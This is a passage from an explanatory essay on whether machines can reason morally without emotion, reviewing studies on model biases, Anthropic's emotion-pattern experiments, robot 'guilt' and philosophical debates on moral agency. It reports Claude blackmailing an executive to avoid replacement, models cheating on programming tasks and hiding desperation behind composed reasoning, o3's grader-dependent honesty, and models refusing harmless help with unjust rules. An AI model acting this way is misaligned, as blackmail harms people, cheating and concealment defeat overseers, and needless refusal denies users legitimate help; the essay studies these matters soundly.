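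Zhu and Lazar also counted the points that only the models or only the philosophers had made, across 11 models and 100 scenarios, and the models had 2.26 times as many. Most of the models' lead came from advice about how to approach the problem, such as presenting both sides fairly or admitting uncertainty. On points about consequences, duties and rights, and people's roles, the models led by 1,448 to 1,330. The philosophers more often mentioned effects on someone's career or on an institution, which depend on the particular case. But Zhu and Lazar had chosen scenarios in which the philosophers seemed to have the most points of their own, so the models would probably do better on an ordinary selection.

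Current models therefore seem to know what kinds of considerations matter about as well as experts do. There is less evidence that they notice important facts that are hard to spot.

### Doing nothing and saying no

A model can identify every relevant fact and still give an answer that depends on how the question was asked. In *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2024), Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. PNAS published the research in 2025. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025).

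Nine of the dilemmas, such as whether to save water during a drought, set a person's own interests against the common good. The models were more altruistic than people in these. The other 13 were moral dilemmas about subjects such as assisted suicide and whistleblowing. In those, the models usually recommended doing nothing, even when acting would help more people. Psychologists call this omission bias. People have it too, but the models had it more strongly, whether or not the action would break a moral rule.

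A model that often answers no could produce the same result, because "no" usually means doing nothing when the question is whether to act. So in a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas to separate a bias towards inaction from a bias towards "no". For example, an employee could ask "Should I report my boss?" or "Should I keep quiet about my boss?", and answering no would mean keeping quiet in the first case but reporting in the second. Most models had both biases, so rewording a question could reverse their advice. People showed no general preference for "no". A third study, with 491 people, found the same two biases in models' answers to everyday dilemmas from Reddit.

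To find the source of the biases, the researchers compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version with only pretraining did not show them, and neither did one that other developers had trained on data from psychology experiments. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The researchers concluded that the biases probably come from training models to behave the way companies and users want a chatbot to. Their comparison covers one family of models and doesn't identify which part of the training was responsible.

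A preference for inaction can be sensible in an adviser. A chatbot usually gets only one side of a story and can't check it, so it has good reason to hesitate before telling someone to report their boss. But this reason for caution doesn't excuse contradictory answers to equivalent questions. Preferring inaction would also be a poor policy for a rescuer, since doing nothing at the river would have removed any chance Spooner or Sarah had of surviving.

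Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that even changing the labels of two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could shift models' answers. They argue that earlier conclusions about models' moral preferences are therefore not valid, because the researchers had partly measured the effects of the layout.

The format of a test can also make a model look worse than it is. When RIET Lab tested how well twelve frontier models apply moral principles, it traced a large share of the low scores to the required output format and the framing of the task. Some models won't give a verdict until someone insists. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet dilemmas in the same words it had used with people. If a model replied that as an AI it had no moral preferences, the researchers told it to pick an option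 anyway. Its choice might then reflect how it handles an insistent user more than how it judges the dilemma.

Developers have since replaced all the models that Cheung and colleagues tested. The 2026 experiment with added noise doesn't show whether newer models have the same biases, because its task was to list relevant features, not to choose between acting and doing nothing.

### From judging to acting

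Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognise moral reasons from the disposition to act on them, a distinction close to that between moral judgement and moral motivation. Most tests so far measure only the ability to recognise moral reasons. Claude could presumably have explained what is wrong with blackmail before it threatened to expose Kyle's affair, just as psychopaths can often say which acts are wrong. Kilov and colleagues accept that their results don't show how a model would behave in practice.

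Some research comes closer to practice by testing whether models will help a person get round a bad rule. Lazar, Cameron Pattison and Lorenzo Manuali wrote cases in which a user asks for help evading an unjust, absurd or illegitimate rule, and in which helping would do no harm. They mixed these with cases in which a model would be right to refuse. According to Lazar, the GPT models refused nearly as often in the first kind of case as in the second, while Grok often helped in both. Gemini and Claude distinguished the two kinds better but were still too deferential to rules.

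Such deference would bring back the main weakness of rule-based systems, which apply a rule even when the people who wrote it would have wanted an exception. Lazar attributes this deference to the models' training, not a lack of ability. If he is right, the models could often identify a rule that makes no sense and still tell the user to follow it.

A model's preferences also need to be consistent for people to predict what it will do in a new case. Lazar's group wrote 100 series of seven statements, each describing a better outcome than the one before, and had models choose between each statement and 30 others. If a model sometimes prefers saving ten strangers to another outcome, it should prefer saving a hundred strangers to that outcome at least as often. The best models scored between 70% and 80% for this consistency, while a model with no post-training scored 10%. Models seemed more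 consistent on subjects close to their alignment training. That would be worrying for unforeseen situations, but the group has not yet tested whether alignment training explains the pattern.

Existing results reveal little about how language models choose whom to rescue when people have unequal odds of survival. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* put the Moral Machine's driverless-car scenarios to many older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and measured, for example, whether they favoured the young over the old. The scenarios, like those shown to human visitors to the Moral Machine website, involved only certain deaths, so the results don't show how a model would weigh unequal odds. The newer test of moral sensitivity groups its cases by moral concern and social setting, so it gives no separate result for rescues.

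A robot at a river would also have to rely on what it could see and hear rather than on a written description. Lazar and his colleagues have begun to study this with first-person videos. They labelled 190 clips by hand, noting what mattered morally in each, what reasons for acting this gave and what a sensible person might do. Even a short clip contains many irrelevant details, so it tests moral sensitivity better than a paragraph does. The group has no human results for comparison and makes no definitive claim about how well models reason about what they see.

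## Do machines have anything that does the work of emotion?

When someone watches a video of a toddler beside a pond, alarm directs their attention to the toddler and makes them want to shout. They don't need to list the relevant features first. If the toddler has fallen in before, the memory of that fright makes the alarm come sooner. A machine that cannot feel alarm would need something else to direct its attention, push it to act and make it more careful after a mistake. Language models seem to have picked up something like this from human text, and engineers have tried to build it into other machines.

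### How Anthropic looked for emotions

Researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which characters experienced each of 171 emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud". They then fed the stories back into the model and recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers that changes with every word the model reads. For each emotion, they identified the pattern in those numbers that was characteristic of the stories about that emotion.

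A pattern found this way might only detect the word "afraid", or the style in which Claude writes about frightened people. So the researchers tested the patterns on a large and varied collection of documents, and each responded most strongly to passages clearly linked to its emotion. They also checked this with the painkiller test, in which only the dose in the user's message changed. As the dose rose, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker, so the patterns were not just responding to emotional vocabulary.

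Because the patterns are numbers, researchers can strengthen or weaken one and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They tried this with 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. Given two activities, Claude usually chose the one that more strongly activated patterns for pleasant emotions. When the researchers amplified one of these patterns while Claude read about an activity, Claude became more likely to choose that activity. The patterns therefore influence Claude's choices and don't just accompany them.

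### Desperate, calm and nervous

The researchers also ran the blackmail test, with an executive's affair as the secret, on an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic never released. The model used blackmail in 22% of runs. In one run, "desperate" rose sharply as the model noted it had only seven minutes left and decided to use blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails. According to Goldenberg and Gross, pushing the model towards desperation and away from calm raised the blackmail rate to 72%, and pushing it the other way cut the rate to zero. Amplifying "calm" also made the model cheat less on impossible programming tasks.

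Unpleasant emotions did not always make Claude behave worse. Weakening "nervous" led to more blackmail, as though the model had lost its hesitation. Moderate anger also led to more blackmail, but under strong anger the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it with no secret to use as a threat. The effect of "nervous" resembles Damasio's card game, where healthy players began to sweat before they reached for a bad deck. But those players were nervous because they had just lost money, and Claude had no past experience of blackmailing someone and regretting it.

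In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, the neuroscientist Nicole Rust notes that activating "happy", "loving" and "calm" led the model to agree with false statements. She also gives an example in which desperation was useful. When Claude detected that it had used much of its computing budget, "desperate" rose and the model planned to work more efficiently. A developer therefore couldn't make the model behave well just by activating pleasant emotions.

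The active pattern was not always visible in what the model wrote. When the researchers weakened "calm", Claude cheated more often, with outbursts in capital letters. When they amplified "desperate", cheating rose by just as much, but Claude's written reasoning sometimes looked composed and methodical. Anthropic suggests monitoring the patterns directly, and warns that training a model not to express emotion might only teach it to hide what is going on inside. The robot at the river showed no sign of regret, but a machine's manner seems to be a poor guide to its internal states.

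### A concept or an emotion?

Anthropic does not claim that Claude feels anything. Rust compares emotion with memory, a word we use both for the experience of remembering and for what a laptop does when it retrieves a photo. People still disagree about whether Claude has emotions in the second, functional sense.

Goldenberg and Gross think the researchers have found the model's *concepts* of emotions. A psychologist who understands panic can predict, without panicking, what a panicking person will do. The researchers' method fits this view, since they extracted the patterns from stories about invented characters. Luo Lab's *How Emotions Affect LLMs* explains that the model also tracks different characters' emotions separately. In the blackmail test, the "desperate" pattern first rose when Claude read an email in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet.

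However, the same pattern then changed what Claude itself did, and a psychologist's knowledge of panic doesn't normally have that effect. Anthropic compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance. Unlike an actor on stage, though, a model with access to email can send the threat to a real person, and it makes little difference to that person whether the model was desperate or only playing someone who was.

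Goldenberg and Gross also think the patterns are too consistent to be emotions. They cite an analysis of hundreds of brain-imaging studies that found no distinct region for each emotion, and later work showing that brain activity during the same emotion varies between people and occasions. This objection seems weaker than their point that fear reorganises a person's thinking. They accept that a crowd, which has no brain of its own, can be afraid. If an emotion doesn't need a brain, it presumably doesn't need to vary as brain activity does.

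They have a stronger case when they say that an emotion should last. Anthropic found that the patterns mostly track whatever emotion is relevant to the words the model is about to produce. If Claude writes a story about a frightened sailor, the patterns follow the sailor's emotions and may return to Claude's own when the story ends. In the programming tasks, the "desperate" pattern rose after each failed attempt and subsided once the tests passed, which looks like a mood building up. But the failures were still in the text the model was reading, so it could have recomputed how desperate the situation was at every step, whereas a person can stay frightened long after forgetting the cause.

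*Functional Emotion Without Character* raises the problem of whether a machine's functional emotions are appropriate to the situation. An emotion can't be accurate in the way a belief can, only appropriate. Fear at an overdose is clearly appropriate, while desperation about a computing budget may not be. The experiments show that the patterns affect behaviour, but a rescuer also needs them to arise at the right time and in the right proportion. Fear for Sarah would be unhelpful if it crowded out all concern for Spooner, even though it would still be a functional emotion.

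### Does emotional wording change the verdict?

The emotions a person expresses when asking a question can also affect a model's verdicts. Saim and Jiang (2026) tested this in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, using 4,678 morally contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. GPT-5.1 wrote two versions of each situation, adding a pleasant emotion to one and an unpleasant emotion to the other. For example, a parent cut a teenage daughter off from the internet "feeling relief" in one version and "feeling sadness" in the other. Seven models rated how acceptable each version was, from 1 (a clear moral violation) to 7 (entirely acceptable or praiseworthy).

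A second test used groups of four almost identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect your boyfriend to take you to dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims and counted the groups in which the unreasonable claims then got higher ratings than the reasonable ones.

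| Model | Average shift, pleasant emotion | Average shift, unpleasant emotion | Groups reversed (pleasant / unpleasant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |

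Pleasant emotions usually made an act seem more acceptable, and unpleasant ones made it seem less so. The more capable models were less affected. Some emotions had the opposite effect. Remorse raised acceptability ratings, perhaps because people who regret what they did seem to deserve some forgiveness. Relief could lower them, perhaps because it suggests the narrator expected trouble.

A shift in the rating can be justified when the added emotion gives the narrator a motive. Some of the rewritten situations began with phrases such as "Out of anger", and it is reasonable to think worse of a parent who punishes a child out of anger than of one who does it out of compassion. The reversals are harder to justify, since feeling joy does not make cheating on your boyfriend a reason for him to buy you dinner.

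Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not share the models' pattern, but only four people took part. They rated 100 of the situations, and their average rating rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with a pleasant emotion and to 4.07 with an unpleasant one. One of the four showed the models' usual pattern. Two of the models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B, gave higher ratings with either kind of emotion, as the people did on average.

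The experiment varied the narrator's emotion, not the model's. Amplifying a model's pattern for disgust while it judges a neutral story would be closer to hypnotising people to feel disgust at the word "often".

### Guilt as a running total

Nobody designed Claude's emotion patterns, but engineers at the Georgia Institute of Technology deliberately gave armed robots a kind of guilt. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe one component that blocks attacks forbidden by the laws of war and another that responds when an attack turns out worse than expected. The second component keeps a running total, which the researchers call guilt, though they add that the robot feels nothing. Leaving out two terms that play no part in their example, each bad result adds this amount:

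```
added guilt = importance factor ×
              (∞ × friendly casualties
              + 1 × civilian casualties
              + 50 × excess civilian casualties
              + 25 × excess damage to buildings)
```

"Excess" means beyond what the target's importance allowed. The importance factor is 1 for a minor mission, 0.75 for a medium one and 0.5 for a major one.

In a simulated mission of medium importance, a robot aircraft bombs enemy soldiers and predicts no harm to civilians. The bomb kills two civilians and badly damages a building. The robot counts this as one step of excess for each kind of harm, so it adds 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75 to its running total. (The researchers' sum also includes infinity times zero friendly casualties, which is mathematically undefined but apparently counts as zero here.) The new total is above the limit for bombs, so the robot may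 only use less destructive weapons. A second strike kills more civilians and takes the total to its maximum of 100. The robot can still scout, but all its weapons switch off until a human operator overrides the system or reviews what happened.

The weights are only placeholders, but the design has odd consequences whatever their values. The two deaths added just 1.5 points, and the other 56.25 came from harm the robot had not predicted. If the robot had predicted both deaths and the damage, and the target had been important enough to allow them, the strike would have added only 1.5 points. The same strike on a major mission would have added only 38.5. People usually feel guiltier about harm they caused knowingly, so this total seems to measure surprise more than guilt.

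Surprise is still useful in an unforeseen situation, because any unexpected harm makes the robot more cautious, even without a rule for what went wrong. This caution suits a bomber better than a rescuer. A bomber can always hold its fire, but a rescue robot that had lost confidence and stayed on the bank would have let both Spooner and Sarah drown.

Human guilt also leads people to apologise, make amends and work out what they did wrong. The robot's guilt total never falls during a mission, so the robot cannot make up for anything, and the engineers had not yet built the part that would turn its mistakes into new prohibitions. The total works much like penalty points on a driving licence. *Moral Emotions for Autonomous Agents* uses Arkin's design to illustrate a limited kind of autonomy and argues that full moral autonomy needs a motivational component. Arkin and colleagues can reply that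 a robot that can stop using its weapons after an unexpected disaster is better than one that can't. They are less convincing on compassion, which they had no good way to model. They argue that a robot shows compassion anyway if it strictly obeys the laws of war, because those laws protect civilians and the wounded, but the same reasoning would make Moor's cash machine honest because it pays out the right amount.

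### Adding feelings to the sum

In *Moral Coppélia*, Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues made simulated emotion part of the decision. Their program scores each possible action on how well it serves moral goals, such as avoiding harm and respecting a patient's autonomy. It also scores how far the action serves the program's own goals and how close it would bring the program to the emotions it is set to seek. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the three scores.

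The researchers used this to explain why people treat Thomson's switch and footbridge cases differently. Suppose, for illustration, that saving the five scores 0.8 for morality and doing nothing scores 0.5, that morality and emotion have equal weight, and that none of the program's own goals are at stake. If throwing the switch and doing nothing both score 0.5 for emotion, throwing the switch scores 0.65 overall and doing nothing scores 0.5, so the program throws the switch. If pushing the man scores only 0.1 for emotion, it scores 0.45 overall, so the program does nothing.

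The program gives the usual human answers because its designers assumed that pushing somebody would feel worse, so it can't show that those answers are right. An earlier version without emotion had already reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists in six real medical cases. The researchers added emotion to imitate people, who often depart from what ethicists recommend. In one study, 153 participants estimated how likely they would be to commit a crime in each of four scenarios. The researchers fitted the model to half the data, and it predicted the other half best when it included moral, rational and emotional factors.

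A model that predicts crime well is not necessarily a good guide to conduct. The paper's example of an expected emotion is the excitement of shoplifting, which would give anyone who wanted excitement a reason to shoplift. A designer who gives a machine feelings therefore has to use their own moral judgement to decide which ones.

### A body to look after

Damasio, whose theory of somatic markers holds that bodily feelings play a part in every decision, thinks a machine needs something of its own at stake. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes a proposal that he and Kingson Man published in 2019. Living things must keep their temperature and chemistry within narrow limits, a process called homeostasis, and feelings signal when something needs attention. A robot whose owners keep it charged and repaired doesn't need such signals. Man and Damasio suggested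 building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that a cut could endanger the robots and they would detect it. They expected a robot concerned with its own survival to find creative solutions to new problems, so that nobody would have to "hard-code a robot for every eventuality".

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tested a small part of this idea on a neural network that learned to recognise handwritten digits. Digits from 0 to 4 could lower the network's learning rate, which is how much it changes after each example, and digits from 5 to 9 could raise it. At regular intervals, the network tested on recent examples which rate would make it more accurate, then accepted or refused the effect of the digit it was shown. If it misread the digit, it could get the direction of the effect wrong.

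The researchers then swapped the labels of two digits, so that every picture of a zero, for example, now counted as a nine. With no swaps, an ordinary network with a fixed learning rate did slightly better than the vulnerable one. With a swap every 100 digits, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to the level of guessing, while the vulnerable network kept improving.

This result does not show that vulnerability caused the benefit. The vulnerable network could test a new learning rate before adopting it, while the ordinary network couldn't change its rate and a third network changed its rate at random. A fairer comparison would include a network that could test and choose its learning rate freely, whatever digit it was shown. If that network did as well as the vulnerable one, the benefit would have come from the testing.

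A body to protect could also make a machine's moral decisions harder. The robot at the river had nothing to gain from either rescue, but one that feared water damage might have hesitated to go in. Asimov put self-preservation last among his laws for this reason. Man and Damasio would address the problem by giving robots two rules of their own, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy". Damasio tells Crable in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?* that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". But somebody would still have to define harm to others and decide how much it should upset the robot. Asimov's First Law left both problems unsolved. And if the dangers to Spooner and Sarah both upset the robot, it would still have to choose which of them to save.

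Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue that machines which merely recognise emotions and perform empathy will tend to behave like sociopaths, and that preventing this requires artificial vulnerability. The analogy is imperfect, because human sociopaths exploit others to satisfy their own desires, and a machine need not have any. But a machine can act selfishly even without a body to protect, as Claude did when it resorted to blackmail to avoid being replaced.

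### Can other people's histories stand in for one's own?

People learn what hurts others from their emotional history, and a machine can probably learn much of this from text. Most people know only a few kinds of grief firsthand and rely on what others tell them for the rest. Adam Smith thought we can know even a brother's pain only by imagining it. A language model trains on accounts of far more bereavement, betrayal and shame than anyone could live through. The record has gaps, since babies can't write and adults leave out much that seems too obvious or embarrassing to mention. Still, the patients whose brains were damaged in adulthood lost much of their feeling but kept much of what it had taught them, so a learner may be able to have the lessons without the feeling.

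Claude also seems to have learned some of its reactions from human text. Anthropic found that the emotion patterns come mainly from pretraining, while post-training changes how readily each one becomes active. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, post-training increased "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" activity and reduced "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" activity. We might look for the cause of a similar change in a person's temperament in their life, but Claude's came from further training, and the developers may not have intended it. Reactions learned from human text also include human faults, because desperate characters in stories often do terrible things. Anthropic suggests that pretraining text include more examples of people who stay composed under pressure.

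Researchers could measure what the written record of human emotion contributes by training two models on equal amounts of text, with first-person accounts of grief, guilt and affection left out of one model's text. If that model identified what mattered in new cases as well as the other did, the record would be less important than it seems.

Text is a poorer substitute for the consequences of one's own actions. A child who teases a friend too cruelly may lose the friend. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Emotion*, point out that a model trained on human ratings learns which comforting phrases score well but gets no information about whether they comforted anybody. They contrast this with iCub robots that sense their own battery levels and move more cautiously as the power runs down, although nobody programmed them to be anxious. Developers could narrow the gap by giving a model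 data on what happened to people who took its advice. The model could learn from that without suffering, so lived experience may be useful because of the feedback rather than the pain.

People's emotional experiences also accumulate. *Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that to have an emotional character, an artificial system would need a body that gives it something at stake, enough continuity for emotional episodes to add up to a history, and a model of itself that ties this history to lasting values. A language model usually starts each conversation with the same internal numbers, however upsetting the last conversation was. Developers can let it keep notes, but it then reads about its own past as text, just as it reads about anyone else's. Such notes may be enough for keeping a promise, since a man with amnesia can keep one he finds in his diary. It is less clear that reading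 about a past mistake would make the model as careful as living through one makes a person.

A lived history is also limited because it contains so few cases. The crash taught Spooner how terrible it is to survive in a child's place, more thoroughly than any amount of reading could have. But he also learned to distrust robots in general from his experience with just one, which had saved his life.

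## Is a machine that feels nothing a moral agent?

Spooner resents the robot that pulled him out of the water, but not the water. In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), the British philosopher P. F. Strawson observed that we resent people for the ill will or indifference their acts express, and that we largely suspend this attitude towards small children and people with severe mental illness. Spooner's resentment therefore makes sense only if the robot was a moral agent, a being that could act for moral reasons and be held responsible. Many philosophers think a machine without feelings can't act for moral reasons or be held responsible.

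### Valuing without feeling

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, borrows a creature from the philosophy of mind. A zombie, in this sense, behaves exactly like a person and may even cry at sad films, but it has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and break promises without ever feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble this creature in some of the tasks they perform, and argues roughly as follows:

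1. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
2. Only a being that values things can act for moral reasons.
3. Only a being that can feel pleasure and pain can value things.
4. Algorithms and moral zombies feel neither.
5. So neither algorithms nor moral zombies are moral agents.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Suppose a woman asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps off. Véliz doubts that the zombie is responding to the reason the woman gave, because it has never been in pain. Véliz doesn't require experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour. But in Véliz's view, a being that has never felt anything can only have "values" in the form of a list with numbers attached.

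In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that people often understand the moral importance of experiences they can't imagine. Nobody knows what suffering is like for an octopus, but many people understand why it would be wrong to torture one. A zombie could know that people in pain want the pain to stop, and how pain affects what they do. Semler thinks this knowledge is enough for the zombie to have obligations, and asks defenders of the third premise to explain what feeling some pain itself would add.

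Some evidence comes from people born unable to feel physical pain. Nicolas Danziger and colleagues (2006) tested twelve of them. They recognised pain in other people's faces about as well as anyone else, and they knew roughly how much various injuries hurt. But when they watched clips of accidents without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, they tended to underestimate the pain, particularly if they scored low on empathy. So people can learn a lot about pain without feeling it, but may overlook it when the victim's reaction is hidden. This doesn't refute Véliz, because these people had presumably felt grief, fear and embarrassment.

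Véliz, following Hume, also argues that an agent can change its behavior for a reason only if it feels moved by that reason. Semler answers that a desire is whatever combines with a belief to produce action, and that it need not feel like anything. A teacher who wants a marker so she can write on the whiteboard usually has no particular feeling about it. A machine without feelings would get no pleasure from satisfying its own desires, so it might have more desires about others' welfare than about its own. But somebody would have to build a machine with such desires, and Semler admits that the possibility is still partly speculative.

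One of Véliz's supporting claims, made in 2021, is that people can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That now looks dated, because anyone can give a language model an argument and see it change its answer. But the change may be a response to pressure, and a model whose advice reverses when someone rewords the question is not responding only to reasons. Researchers could test whether the quality of an argument matters by presenting good and bad arguments with equal insistence.

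### The right act for the wrong reason

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser discussed weapons that choose their own targets. Their first argument was that a robot can only follow a code and that no code can capture moral judgement. In *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), John Danaher objected that a machine might instead learn moral principles from examples, as language models have since done to some extent.

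Purves and colleagues' second argument would apply even to a machine that always reached the right verdict. A racist might join a just war because the enemy soldiers belong to an ethnic group he longs to kill. Even if he obeyed the laws of war and shot only legitimate targets, there would still seem to be something wrong with sending him. Sending a sociopath who obeyed the same laws without caring who died would also be disturbing. Purves and colleagues concluded that whoever makes decisions about life and death should act for the right reasons. They thought machines cannot act for reasons at all, so there is always an objection to letting a machine decide whom to kill.

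They accepted that other considerations can outweigh this objection. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who is slow and makes mistakes, attacking the wrong target 20% of the time, and a machine that does so 5% of the time. In a hundred attacks, choosing the soldier would mean fifteen more attacks on the wrong target, which is a lot to accept for better motives. Real soldiers don't always have good motives either. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a machine that cannot act for a wrong reason is morally preferable to troops who will probably, but not certainly, act for a right one.

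Purves and colleagues accept that the objection also has an odd consequence. It counts against a landmine that can recognise and spare civilians but not against an ordinary landmine, because only the first chooses whom to kill. They would still consider the first landmine better in other respects.

For rescues, the argument is weaker. John Stuart Mill wrote in *Utilitarianism* (1861) that someone who saves a person from drowning does right "whether his motive be duty, or the hope of being paid for his trouble". Spooner was better off with a rescuer that had no reasons than with no rescuer. But motives affect what a rescuer does next time, and someone who rescues people for money may not help a victim who is poor. The late version of o3 was somewhat similar, because its honesty depended on what it predicted the grader would reward.

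That kind of experiment could also test whether a machine acts for the right reasons. Véliz cites the philosopher Nomy Arpaly, who holds that an act deserves praise if the agent does it for the same reasons that make it right. By that standard, a model should keep a promise because the supervisor is relying on it, not because of the reward. Haas and colleagues set a similar standard for moral competence in language models. If a model passed such tests, Purves and colleagues would have to say what else acting for a reason requires. If their answer was feeling, their argument would depend on Véliz's.

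### A life that guilt could spoil

*Why machines cannot be moral* (Sparrow, 2021) describes a man called Adam whose father is in a coma. If the doctors hold back, his father will probably die and his organs could save three people. If they do everything they can, he will probably live another ten years in worse health. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps well that night. Sparrow thinks this is foolish, whereas using an app to calculate mortgage payments is sensible. A calculation has the same answer whoever does it, but the decision about his father is Adam's, and any remorse about it will be his too.

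Sparrow, who draws on the Australian philosopher Raimond Gaita, adds that moral advice has authority only if the adviser's life gives it weight. "Try to forgive him" means more from a woman whose son was murdered than it does printed on a tea towel. A machine has no life that could give its advice this weight. Sparrow also thinks a machine cannot face a moral decision of its own, because we can't make sense of the idea that its life "might be blighted by guilt or transformed by forgiveness".

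Adam's mistake may have little to do with the app being a machine. If he had asked a panel of human ethicists, followed their advice without thinking and slept just as well, he would have been just as shallow. People also find moral wisdom in books by unknown authors. Nobody knows who wrote the Book of Job, but grieving people have turned to it for more than two thousand years. Sparrow could reply that readers assume its author had suffered. This seems right, since many people would value a condolence letter less if they learned that a language model had written it.

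Sparrow's argument relies more on emotional history than the others do. An engineer could meet Véliz's objection by building a machine that felt pain on its first day, but that machine would still have no past to give its words authority. However, the argument better supports the claim that a machine lacks authority as an adviser than the claim that it cannot decide well, because a rescuer, for example, does not need to persuade anyone that it is wise.

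In *Moral Appearances*, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2010) discussed the worry that a robot that followed moral rules without emotion would be like a psychopath, and therefore dangerous. Psychopaths' answers on standard moral tests are close to normal, so the comparison counts less against such a robot than it seems to. Coeckelbergh then argued that people can't check each other's feelings and have to rely on appearances. A robot that convincingly appeared to have moral emotions might therefore be able to take part in moral life.

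How people appear is useful evidence of what they feel. Sobbing, for example, usually accompanies grief and is hard to fake for long. But a company could make a robot sob whenever that would please its customers, so the robot's appearance would be better evidence of the company's marketing than of what the robot feels.

### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a much broader idea of moral agency in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They counted something as an agent if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its own state without an outside trigger, and can change how it behaves by learning from its interactions. An agent is a *moral* agent if its actions can cause moral good or evil. One of their examples is a search-and-rescue dog, which is only playing a game and which nobody holds morally responsible, but which is still the source of something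 good when it finds a missing person.

For Floridi and Sanders, an artificial agent that does harm is accountable in the sense that the harm came from it. People can modify it, disconnect it or delete it without deciding whether it deserves blame. Véliz objects that tornadoes also operate without human help. Floridi and Sanders can answer that a tornado doesn't learn from experience. But a spam filter does, and by their definition it is a moral agent if it deletes an urgent message from a hospital. Their category may help people decide which systems to monitor, but it doesn't justify Spooner's resentment, because it includes spam filters, which it would be silly to resent.

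Functional accounts of moral agency require more than this. According to a common theory of action, a reason combines a belief with a desire or some other favourable attitude. A machine might have internal states that play these two roles. In the rescue robot, one state could represent Spooner as more likely to survive, and another could steer the robot towards saving people. If the two states together cause the rescue, the robot has made a moral decision in a functional sense, whether or not it felt anything. Some defenders of such accounts still deny that the machine is responsible, because they think responsibility also requires free will and genuine mental states. On their view, the machine would meet only half of the definition of a moral agent.

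Semler thinks a machine without consciousness could also recognise moral reasons and act on them. The argument is close to Kantian accounts, which base moral agency on this ability. Suppose a man can take a short route home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would hurt nobody. He has to notice the danger, count it against the short route, and take the longer one because of it. Semler argues that none of these steps requires feeling. Moral understanding also involves following an explanation of why something is wrong, putting it in one's own words and applying it to a similar case. Imagine a zombie that behaves like a person but has no consciousness. If it injured someone, could explain why that was wrong and offered compensation, Semler doesn't think its lack of feeling would excuse it.

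Semler doesn't think simple chatbots are moral agents. Today's language models can often explain why an act is wrong and recognise a similar case, but it is much less certain that they will act on that judgement when doing so takes longer.

Kant gives this view only qualified support. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he wrote that a human being with no moral feeling at all would be "morally dead", and he thought the moral law moves people through a feeling of respect, which reason itself produces. But he was describing beings whose inclinations pull them away from duty, and he thought a perfectly rational will would follow the moral law without being commanded. A robot with no temptations might be more like that will than like a person without a conscience, provided it was rational in Kant's sense. That would require it to act on principles it had recognised for itself, not just ones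 its makers had installed.

### Would a rescuer be better without emotion?

Ronald Arkin, who designed the armed robots with a running total of guilt, has argued that robots could behave better in war than people do, because they would not act out of fear, anger or a desire for revenge. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* points out that the robots would only have to be better than the average soldier, not perfect. Arkin relied on a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten soldiers and marines admitted to needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking a civilian, and those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to have mistreated civilians. The survey makes Arkin's claim plausible, though it doesn't prove that anger caused the mistreatment.

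The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a related argument about kinder feelings in *Against Empathy* (2016). By empathy he means feeling what someone else feels. He compares it to a spotlight because it picks out one person, often someone nearby or similar to us, and neglects everyone else. One of his examples is Batson's experiment, in which people who imagined Sheri's feelings moved her ahead of needier children. A rescuer guided by empathy might go to whoever was screaming loudest.

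But Bloom prefers compassion to empathy. Compassion is a warm concern for other people that doesn't involve sharing their distress, and he thinks reason should guide it. His argument therefore doesn't support a rescuer who feels nothing.

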